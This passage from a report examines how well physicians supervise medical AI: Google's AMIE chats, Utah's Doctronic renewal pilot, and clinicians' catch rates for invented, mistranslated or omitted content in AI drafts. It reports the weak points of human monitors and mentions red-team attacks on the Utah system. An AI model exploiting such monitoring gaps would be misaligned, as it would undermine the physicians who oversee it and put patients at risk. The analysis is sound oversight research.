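After each chat, three internists from a group of eight rated its quality from the transcript. Some of the eight were also supervisors, but none rated a chat she had supervised. The ratings were mostly favourable. By the median of each case's three ratings, the past medical history was inadequate in two chats, the family history in four and the medication history in one. An incomplete medication history can be dangerous, yet no supervisor had stopped a chat over one. The supervisor may have noticed the gap and reasonably left it to the doctor, who would see the patient within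 days. The ratings don't show whether this happened, because the internists rated whole conversations rather than individual errors.

Eight weeks after the visits, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the charts of 98 patients and decided on the most reasonable final diagnosis for each. The other two patients had not gone to their appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses contained the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 cases. Its first suggestion matched in 55.

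The estimate of *p* is about 10% if every list without the final diagnosis counts as an error, and 44% if every wrong first suggestion does. The supervisors made no stops, which is compatible with both figures. It would be unfair to call all of these cases missed errors, because neither AMIE nor the supervisor could examine the patient or see the later test results, so some diagnoses were probably impossible to make at the time. A useful detection rate requires a definition of error that a competent supervisor could apply during the conversation.

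The final diagnosis was also a weaker reference standard than it may seem, because no test had confirmed it in 52 of the 98 cases. Many of these diagnoses must have come from the doctor at the urgent care visit, to whom the team had sent AMIE's list. If the list influenced the doctor, the researchers were judging AMIE against a diagnosis that its own output had helped shape. In 57% of 44 surveys, doctors who had read the material thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in the cases without a confirming test, but the difference was not significant and could mean only that those patients had simpler illnesses.

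The urgent care doctor was meant to be a further safeguard, but in 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned, they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. In one survey, a doctor rated the preparation with AMIE as "somewhat harmful". Brodeur and colleagues don't explain what prompted that rating, but it had not led to a safety stop.

The researchers also compared AMIE's plans for tests and treatment with the doctors' own plans. Internists who didn't know whose plans were whose found no significant difference in safety, but judged the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. This comparison provides little evidence about the supervision, because AMIE's plans went only to the researchers and the supervisors never had to decide whether to stop one from reaching a patient.

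### What the supervisors thought

Five of the seven supervisors agreed to an interview after the study. They described AMIE as thorough and said its assessment of the case generally matched their own. Most problems occurred before the chat started and involved passwords, microphone permissions and screen sharing. Once patients were connected, the supervisors mainly observed the conversations. Older patients often took a long time because they typed slowly or had long lists of medicines.

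The physicians worried mostly about situations that had not come up. They wondered whether AMIE would recognise an urgent case, whether it might worsen a patient's health anxiety, and whether doctors would rely on it too much. They compared its level to that of a resident, a doctor still in specialist training.

The experienced physicians found very little to do, which is encouraging, although supervisors may be less alert when errors are rare. Each of the seven supervised only about 14 completed conversations on average over several months, probably too few for boredom to become a serious problem. A physician who watched such chats all day might be less attentive, but the researchers planted no errors to test this.

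Brodeur and colleagues warn that patients may also have behaved unusually because they knew a physician was watching. They may have been less inclined to argue with AMIE or confront it with things they had read online, and such challenges can make a language model's answers less safe. Clinic staff had also screened out emergencies. AMIE never had to send anyone to an emergency department, so the study can't show whether it would have done so in time. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, and all needed a laptop or desktop computer.

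The paper suggests that continuous monitoring by a physician can serve as a "gold standard" for overseeing what language models tell patients. That seems right if "gold standard" means the strictest protection now available. If live supervision is used to measure errors, it would need to be tested against something else, such as a blinded review of the transcripts. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study, and many of the authors work for Google, which is another reason for outsiders to do such a review.

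### Other chatbots under close supervision

Brodeur and colleagues say their result is consistent with low intervention rates in two other real-world studies. One tested Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan Health, whose replies a physician must rate within 15 minutes. The other tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot. Staff monitored all its responses and contacted the patient about any inappropriate response or immediate safety concern.

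The three studies agree only loosely, because an "intervention" meant something different in each. The AMIE supervisors could stop a chat before the patient read any more. A patient using Mo could presumably read a bad answer several minutes before a physician rated it. Therabot's staff also had to watch for dangers caused by the patient's condition rather than by the chatbot. A low number of interventions may mean that a chatbot made few serious mistakes, or that the threshold for intervening was high.

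The AI's task also matters. The company Hippocratic AI's agents hand patients over to nurses, but they do only low-risk work without diagnosis. AMIE told patients directly which illnesses they might have. Google had earlier tried a more cautious design in simulations, in which the AI took the history and gave its diagnoses and plan only to a physician.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah became the first state to let an AI system take part legally in decisions to renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The pilot uses a system from Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot and a video-visit service. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has prescribed the drug before. It can't start a new drug, change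 the treatment or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, the parties signed in October 2025. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network for prescription records. The AI then asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, what side effects they have had, what else they take and whether their health has changed. It either recommends a renewal or sends the case to a physician.

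The agreement reduces the physicians' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every AI decision | Before a renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every AI decision | Afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Afterwards |

Two press reports describe these terms differently. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* says physicians will review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, but the agreement sets a limit of 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check a 10% sample in the second phase, but the agreement requires a review of every decision in that phase. State officials can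 amend the plan in writing, so it may have changed. If it now requires only a 10% sample, physicians would review about a tenth as many decisions in the phase when the AI first acts without prior approval.

From the second phase on, a physician's objection comes too late to stop the prescription from going out. In the third phase, the monthly sample includes at most 10% of renewals. Pharmacists can still send any renewal back to a Doctronic physician, and patients can ask for a physician at any point.

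The agreement also lists what the company must measure, including how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree with the AI. It doesn't set a rate of physician agreement that would allow the pilot to advance or force it to stop. Utah can end the whole pilot at any time and for any reason, but outsiders can't know in advance which results would lead officials to do so. The Boston supervisors, by contrast, had written criteria for stopping a single conversation.

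### What the Utah physicians decided

In May, Utah published figures for the first five months of its pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

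The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests. The real number was smaller, and it is only the proportions that come from the pilot.

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) | 720 |
| **AI escalated the case** | 193 | 87 (thought it overly cautious) | 280 |
| **Total** | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

Physicians agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases. When they disagreed, they thought it too cautious more often than too bold. Too much caution is the better error for a system that renews medicines, because a wrong renewal can injure someone, while an unnecessary escalation takes up a physician's time and delays the patient.

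Some coverage gives a figure of 97% instead of 91%. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information, and in 97% of the recommended renewals at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. So the second physicians agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of the cases they reviewed.

The 91% is the better figure to quote, because the second review could only raise the rate. No second physician looked for problems in the renewals that the first one had approved. If second physicians had also reviewed those renewals and objected to 9% of them, as the first physicians did in their review, both physicians would have approved 0.91 × 0.91, or about 83%, of all renewals. This hypothetical figure shows how much the choice of which cases to review again can affect the result.

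The second opinions also make it unclear how many of the first physicians' objections identified real problems. If the second physicians were right, about two-thirds of those objections were false rejections, and only about 22 of the 720 recommended renewals had a real problem. If the first physicians were right, 65 renewals had problems and the second physicians were too lenient. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is some reassurance that the AI isn't making bizarre decisions, but it also suggests that agreement is a crude measure, since an AI that made fewer errors than the physicians might not score any higher.

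### What agreement leaves out

The figures also can't show how many of the 655 approved renewals were wrong. Suppose 40 of the 65 objections were correct. The physicians would then have caught 89% of the wrong renewals if they approved five others, but only 50% if they approved 40 others.

Some errors may well have got past both the AI and the reviewing physician. TechTarget notes that the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the AI didn't discover it, the reviewer probably wouldn't either. Their agreement would then count in the system's favour.

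The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) acknowledged this problem in a memo of 6 May, which listed information that a full health record may contain but a dispensing record may lack. Recent blood tests can show that a patient's kidneys no longer handle metformin, a common diabetes drug, well. A visit note can show that a doctor stopped a medicine that still looks active in pharmacy data. A record may also include a pregnancy or a new diagnosis that the patient doesn't mention.

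The office still decided not to require access to such records. It pointed out that Utah's pharmacists can already give emergency refills based on the pharmacy's own file, and that telehealth services often renew drugs for people whose records they can't see. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and a strict rule could exclude many of them. The memo instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and ask those who decline why.

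Missed medicines do harm people, so this is a fair argument about access, but it is a weaker one about safety, as the office partly conceded. A pharmacist often knows the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. The pilot is for people with chronic diseases, for whom past test results matter most.

The doctor who originally prescribed the drug would be well placed to notice a mistake but gets no alert. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their primary care provider about a renewal, though the company sends the renewal to Surescripts, where a connected health record can retrieve it. Doctronic must tell the state about any complaints and harmful outcomes it becomes aware of, but a patient who goes to hospital with a side effect may never contact the company.

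### How serious were the disagreements?

Doctronic used a published medical risk scale to analyse the cases in which its physicians and its AI disagreed. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy summarised the results in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. All the reported cases were rated "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

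Grading by risk is more useful than an agreement rate alone, because missing a blood test for a vitamin matters much less than missing one for a heart drug. But the grades cover only cases where somebody objected.

Two other checks found concerns that don't appear in the agreement rate. An outside team tried to make the system misbehave and found potential weaknesses to deliberate attacks by users, though the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards reviewed the list of about 190 permitted drugs and criticised several. After consulting clinical experts, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding checks for blood thinners, steroids and a diuretic. Slides for the medical board later recorded that one drug had been removed from the list.

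The memo attributes these concerns to public comments by board members, not to anything the reviewers found in individual cases. Someone who knows flecainide can see the danger from the list alone, but even excellent reviewers might have seen no flecainide error in five months, because probably few of the first patients were taking it.

### Who checked, and who objected?

The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which hopes to show that its system can renew prescriptions without them. They and their employer therefore had an interest in a high agreement rate, and nobody from outside had checked their decisions in the published figures. This doesn't mean that the physicians were careless or dishonest, and they did object to 9% of the recommended renewals. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises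 a commentary by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, who criticised the lack of information about performance and the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation. Utah has since started an independent evaluation, and the state's slides list Mello as a member of an advisory group on healthcare AI.

The strongest opposition came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which called for the pilot's immediate suspension on 20 April. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and confirm that the dose is still right. Without these checks, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

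State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and said that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. They mainly argued that a licensed physician approved every renewal in the first phase, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They also promised that the pilot would have to show consistent safety before moving to the second phase, and invited the board to look at the data.

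The officials had a good case against an immediate halt. With a physician approving each renewal, the risk to patients was probably not much greater than in an ordinary telehealth service. But the officials assumed that the physicians catch the AI's errors, which the pilot had not measured. Their reply also does little to address the board's concern about later phases, when a renewal can go out before any physician sees it.

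The dispute has since eased. The state set up a joint working group with the board, although in June the American College of Physicians (2026) still urged the board to press for strong safeguards. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. Either the pilot had not yet reached 250 patients or the state had chosen to keep it in that phase.

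After physicians judged some escalations overly cautious, Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. This would save physicians time, but a lower threshold for approval may also let through some of the cases they had rightly wanted to see. The state's office, by contrast, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

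As of early December 2026, the pilot's status is unclear. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed it on 9 October alongside newer pilots by the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI. The original agreement was due to expire about two weeks later but allowed one extension of up to 12 months. The state does not appear to have announced whether it granted the extension, whether the pilot has entered its second phase, or what the independent evaluation has found.

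That evaluation could supply the missing detection rate if the evaluators look for errors that the physicians missed. This would require a blinded review that uses patients' full records and includes a random sample of the approved renewals. If the evaluators only confirm that Doctronic reported its physicians' decisions accurately, the 91% will be more trustworthy, but the detection rate will still be unknown.

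## Which errors in AI-written drafts do clinicians correct, and which do they sign?

In a recent trial, doctors in a paediatric emergency department deleted most of the statements that an AI had made up in draft discharge documents, but left in most of the abbreviations it had spelled out wrongly. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to one of two groups. Staff assembled one group's documents from a standard template. For the other group, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, and a doctor reviewed it. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

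The 58 drafts contained 22 additions that nothing in the child's chart supported, and the doctors removed 18 of them. The drafts also contained 22 wrong expansions, where the AI had written out a clinician's shorthand in full but chosen the wrong words, and the doctors corrected only six. An abbreviation such as "MS" is easy to expand wrongly because it can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate. The doctors edited 48 of the drafts, so their review would have looked careful in a log of edits.

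Clinicians therefore detected 82% of the additions and 27% of the wrong expansions. There were few errors of either kind, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 60% to 95% for additions and 11% to 50% for wrong expansions. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But they assume that the errors are independent. The evidence is weaker if the AI misread the same abbreviation in ten drafts, or if one hurried doctor signed several of the drafts with errors.

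Twenty errors of these two kinds stayed in the final documents, about one for every three AI drafts. Most were probably harmless. The researchers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records for physicians, and families in the two groups understood the record about equally well. But only 58 of the 117 records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of serious discrepancies in such records could still be as high as about 5%.

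Doctors caught the two kinds of error at such different rates that an overall detection rate from one system is hard to apply to another. They caught 24 of the 44 errors, or 55%. If nine in ten errors had been unsupported additions, the same doctors would have caught about 76%, and if nine in ten had been wrong expansions, about 33%. If the developer stopped the AI from making these additions altogether, the AI would make half as many errors, but the number in the final documents would fall only from 20 to 16.

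### Made-up statements

Two simulations fit the finding that doctors are fairly good at removing invented content. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases without AI, then took an hour's break and edited AI drafts for the same cases. The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced left it in.

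Those six decisions all concern a single error, so they provide little evidence about how often physicians catch such errors or how experience affects this. The physicians also had an unusually good chance of noticing the invented content, because each had just written a note about the same patient.

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a more restricted version of AMIE, the Google system from the Boston clinic. In each of 60 simulated consultations, it questioned an actor playing a patient but was not supposed to give individual medical advice. It then drafted a medical note and a message to the patient with a diagnosis and a plan. An experienced primary care physician could edit both and decided whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation.

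The researchers read the edits and concluded that the physicians consistently corrected invented statements. This is a qualitative judgement rather than a detection rate, but it is plausible because the physicians had the full transcript next to the draft and could check a suspicious sentence quickly.

### Wrong details that read naturally

The reader has no reason to expect a made-up splint, but a wrong expansion replaces something she does expect and may make perfect sense in its sentence. A doctor who knows the patient may even read the right meaning into it, as people read past their own typos. This is a guess, because the trial recorded what doctors changed, not what they noticed.

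Doctors can miss other kinds of wrong detail too. Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, describe an experiment that they and their colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious messages from patients. Four of the drafts contained errors:

- a typing error in the name of a medicine;
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination;
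- a reply that failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent;
- a reply that put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

The physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address each error adequately. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. So for each error, four to eight physicians edited the draft but left the error in.

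PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 90% of the physicians nevertheless agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. Nineteen of the 20 had "sent" at least one error, including at least 14 of the 15 who thought the drafts were safe.

The one-third detection rate is alarming, though it may not hold in a real clinic. The physicians in the experiment had never met the patients, so they could not notice when a draft conflicted with something they remembered. In real care, they could also ignore a draft and write their own reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots seldom used AI drafts and nearly always needed to edit them. But detection could also be lower in a clinic, because more than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment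 were faulty and physicians may be less alert where errors are rarer.

Clinicians correct many details when they have seen the patient themselves. Of the edited passages that Guo and colleagues classified, 40% concerned tests, procedures or orders, 27% medicines and 9% names or other personal details. In the drafts, clinicians changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit, for example, and corrected which side of the body a problem was on. Most AI drafting tools can't access the patient's chart, so they may misspell a name that the hospital already has on file.

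Only 4.5% of the edited passages involved abbreviations. Clinicians may have overlooked wrong expansions, as they did in the paediatric trial, so the AI's errors with abbreviations may not have been rare. The category also included harmless changes of style, such as shortening "right arm" to "R arm".

Clinicians are probably much more likely to correct an error that looks absurd. *For the record* describes an orthodontic record in which speech recognition software changed an instruction to wear a facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. An orthodontist who read that line would probably notice the mistake. The same review reports that software often misrecognises or omits short replies such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh". If a patient's "no" to a question about chest pain is recorded as "yes", the note may look just as plausible as the correct version.

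### What the draft leaves out

Omissions are probably the most common errors in AI-written notes. Biro and Ratwani describe a second simulation, in which physicians and researchers read 11 scripts of outpatient visits aloud while two AI tools took notes. The 44 drafts contained 127 errors, and omissions were the most frequent type. *For the record* cites rates of 3.45% of transcript sentences for omissions and 1.47% of note sentences for inventions, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

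The review classes 44% of inventions as major, meaning that they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 16.7% of omissions. Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives about 0.6 major inventions per 100 note sentences and about 0.6 major omissions per 100 transcript sentences. A transcript usually has more sentences than the note, so there are probably more major omissions in total. A clinician who removed every invention would still leave many major errors uncorrected.

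Song and colleagues found six omissions in their 50 drafts. Six physicians had also written notes for those cases without AI, and 21 of those 36 notes lacked the same item as the draft. The researchers concluded that the missing items were minor rather than critical to safety. That may be right, but doctors who are short of time can all leave out the same important thing. The comparison does show that not every such omission should be counted as a failure peculiar to AI. It doesn't give a detection rate, because the researchers compared the omissions with the physicians' own notes, not with the edited drafts.

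When an AI-drafted reply to a patient leaves something out, it is often a question. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with replies written by clinicians. A model trained for the task matched the sentences in each pair and estimated what a clinician would have to add or delete. A second model sorted the sentences by type. The table gives the share of replies with each type of content. The AI figures are averages for three small models given no special instructions, so larger or newer models may do better.

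| Content of the reply | Clinicians | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Question about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The AI tended to give an answer where a clinician would have asked for more information. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a news release about the study, gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI suggested she might need to adjust her diet because of the drug, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer could easily approve the AI's reply because it looks complete.

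The clinicians' figures may be somewhat high for everyday care, because in two of the three datasets the researchers paid clinicians to write good replies and gave them a list of useful kinds of content, including questions. Clinicians' replies also differ greatly. On a scale where 1 means a draft needs no editing, the best AI drafts scored 0.26, and other clinicians' replies, treated as drafts, scored 0.24. A difference between a draft and one clinician's reply is therefore weak evidence of an error.

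The news release also suggests that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would writing replies from scratch. The study can't show whether this is true, because no clinician edited the drafts in practice and nobody measured the time.

Some omissions are easier to prevent through better instructions to the AI than to catch in review. When Seegmiller and colleagues added a short description of the eight kinds of content to the instructions, the share of drafts with a question about symptoms rose from 2% to 26%. The share with a question about medicines rose only from 5% to 13%, so a reviewer would still have had much to add.

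### Edits that do not improve the draft

A clinician can also make a good draft worse. In the study by Vedadi and colleagues, independent physicians compared the AI's diagnoses before and after the supervising physician's edits. They judged that the edits improved the diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and worsened them in 13. The edits also tended to worsen the choice of tests, but they improved the follow-up plans.

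The independent physicians judged that 26 of the 60 messages to patients had not been edited appropriately. This is the study's most worrying result, because the messages contain the patients' next steps. Even so, the independent physicians rated the overall quality of the consultation, including the physician's review, as poor or worse in only 20% of cases.

These results do not prove that the AI would have been safer without review. Its diagnoses were already good, which left little room for improvement. The physicians had no special training for the task and may have disagreed with the raters about what a good note should contain. Alphabet, which sells AI, paid for the study and has some interest in the conclusion that doctors' edits add little. But the physicians in Seoul used a different system, and their edits didn't clearly improve accuracy either.

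In that study, three emergency physicians rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. Editing raised the drafts' score for conciseness from 3.98 to 4.23. Completeness fell slightly, from 4.34 to 4.23, and so did correctness, from 4.45 to 4.38. The raters had seen each unedited draft six times, which may have affected their scores. When the researchers counted only the first rating of each case, the differences in completeness and correctness were no longer significant. The raters also agreed poorly about correctness.

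Physicians most likely spent much of their effort on length and style. They took a median of 32 seconds to finish a note with the AI's help, compared with 69.5 seconds without it. A physician can delete a mention of a splint the patient never had in 32 seconds, but probably can't check every statement against the chart.

Counting right and wrong statements also misses many worthwhile edits. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians often made a draft less certain, for example by changing "due to" to "likely due to". After a negative blood test, one clinician replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the muscles and skin, with a suspected drug rash. If the original wording was too confident, leaving it could mislead the next doctor even though every symptom in the note was correct.

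### Does a clash with the chart explain the pattern?

One explanation for these findings is that reviewers catch statements that conflict with the chart or their memory, but miss omissions and errors that read naturally. The available counts give this explanation some support.

| Error in the draft | Source | Caught or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported additions | Yesil | 18 of 22 errors |
| Invented splint and dressing | Song and colleagues | By 5 of 6 physicians |
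| Wrong expansions of abbreviations | Yesil | 6 of 22 errors |
| Misspelled medicine, old vaccine advice or missed urgency of a clot | epocrates | By 5 to 7 of 20 physicians for each error |
| Missed ketoacidosis | Medical Economics | By 5 of 20 physicians |

Only the paediatric trial compared two types of error in the same drafts with the same doctors. The other rows come from different tasks, so the contrast between Seoul and the American experiment may be due more to the setting than to the errors. The categories also overlap. For example, the reply about a stomach bug left out a warning about ketoacidosis and gave a plausible but wrong diagnosis instead.

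The explanation doesn't easily account for some of the evidence. If the original shorthand is still in the chart, a doctor could spot a wrong expansion by comparing the two. But she may look only when something in the draft prompts her to, such as an unexpected procedure, and a familiar medical phrase doesn't prompt her. The misspelled medicine is harder to explain, because at least 13 of the 20 physicians left it uncorrected even though it was visible on the screen. Some may have noticed it and thought it too trivial to fix.

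Clinicians also notice many omissions, as the emergency doctors in Melbourne and the physicians in Taylor and colleagues' pilot did. Physicians who reviewed the restricted version of AMIE often added a recommendation for more urgent care. Clinicians may well spot an omission when they routinely look for that item or remember discussing it with the patient. But none of these studies counted the omissions that remained.

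Doctors might also correct errors according to how much the errors matter. This could explain the results of the paediatric trial, if the doctors saw the wrong expansions and let the harmless ones stand. It is a poor explanation for the patient-message experiment, because missed ketoacidosis can kill a child and 15 of the 20 physicians did not flag it.

These explanations call for different remedies. If doctors overlook wrong expansions, the software could show the original shorthand beside each one, or leave it unexpanded. Biro and Ratwani suggest highlighting critical parts of a draft, such as the names of medicines. That could help reviewers catch a wrong name, but software can't highlight a medicine missing from the text. For omissions, a short list of items the reviewer must look for seems more promising.

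A seeded-error study could test the explanations by giving clinicians drafts with different errors about the same fact. For a patient allergic to penicillin, one draft would add a second, false allergy, another would replace penicillin with a different drug, and a third would leave the allergy out. Researchers would randomly assign the versions to clinicians and afterwards ask whether they had noticed any errors they chose not to correct. Estimating each detection rate to within about ten percentage points would require some 60 to 100 independent errors of each type, roughly three to five times as many as in the paediatric trial.

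## What leads clinicians to accept or reject a wrong recommendation?

In a simulated intensive care unit in London, doctors said they would stop most of the dangerous drug doses an AI recommended, but also more than a quarter of the safe ones. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 intensive care physicians to treat six simulated patients with sepsis. The room had a mannequin, a patient chart, a working monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. The physicians examined each patient and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. The AI's doses then appeared on a screen with four kinds of explanation, and the physicians could revise their own. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

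The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Two of the six were unsafe, with doses of one or both drugs far too low or too high. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase noradrenaline for a patient with leaking, infected heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

Physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts cases where the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Counting these requests is reasonable for a ward with a senior doctor on call, but the 29% leaves them out. Physicians asked for senior help after 36% of the safe recommendations, so with these requests included, they stopped or referred between 36% and 65% of the safe ones.

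The 29% is a false rejection rate. In everyday use, if 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop about 42 of those and 275 safe ones, so about 87% of their stops would be unnecessary. An unnecessary stop does little harm if the physician's own dose is just as good, and nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient with sepsis. But if the AI were better than the physicians on average, patients would lose part of that benefit.

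Physicians could also reject a recommended dose and still be influenced by it. The noradrenaline doses they chose changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Those whose doses changed most tended to ask for a second opinion, so a colleague might have corrected them.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded usable data for 19 of the physicians. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the physicians' eyes rested on the AI screen 962 times on average in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. The physicians did not look significantly more at the explanations in unsafe scenarios, and Festor and colleagues found that they did not go back to the chart, monitor or mannequin more often either.

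This doesn't show that physicians ignored the evidence, because they had examined the patient and chosen a dose a few minutes earlier and could probably recognise an extreme dose without checking again. Physicians looked at each explanation 94 times on average in unsafe scenarios and 75 times in safe ones, but 19 people were too few to tell whether that difference was real.

### Wrong advice that changed clinicians' minds

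Other experiments had much less favourable results. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated each mammogram on a standard scale of suspicion and were far less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience.

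Some of those radiologists might have chosen the wrong category without any advice. To measure automation bias separately from such errors, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans (*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*). The radiologists read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from real commercial AI software and once without. Ten scans had at least one mark where there was no aneurysm.

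| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms placed in the correct category: right suggestion → wrong suggestion | Falsely marked arteries rated "certainly" free of aneurysm: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% → 20% | 63% → 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% → 25% | 60% → 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% → 46% | 63% → 63% |

The inexperienced radiologists also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for the false marks, up from nine without the AI. Yet they benefited most from the AI, finding every aneurysm with it and only 69% without it. An AI can therefore cause new mistakes and still improve a clinician's work overall.

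Clinicians may act on an AI recommendation they don't believe. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. If the finding was wrong, an audit would count the follow-up as accepting a wrong recommendation, even though the radiologist had doubted it.

AI can also mislead clinicians when it doesn't mark anything. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) with ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The experiment was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but the result is worrying because a hospital's override log would not show these cases.

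Language models can mislead physicians too, even those trained to use them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six suggestions for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

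Physicians who received the faulty suggestions scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% in the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. They named the correct diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These scores appear to cover all six cases, only three of which had faulty suggestions. If so, the effect on those three was probably about twice as large. The effect would be larger still among physicians who read the suggestions, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% consulted the model.

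The trial had no group without AI, so it shows how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better without AI advice. It also had no untrained group for comparison. The course may have helped, but it didn't fully protect physicians from bad advice.

### How obvious the error is

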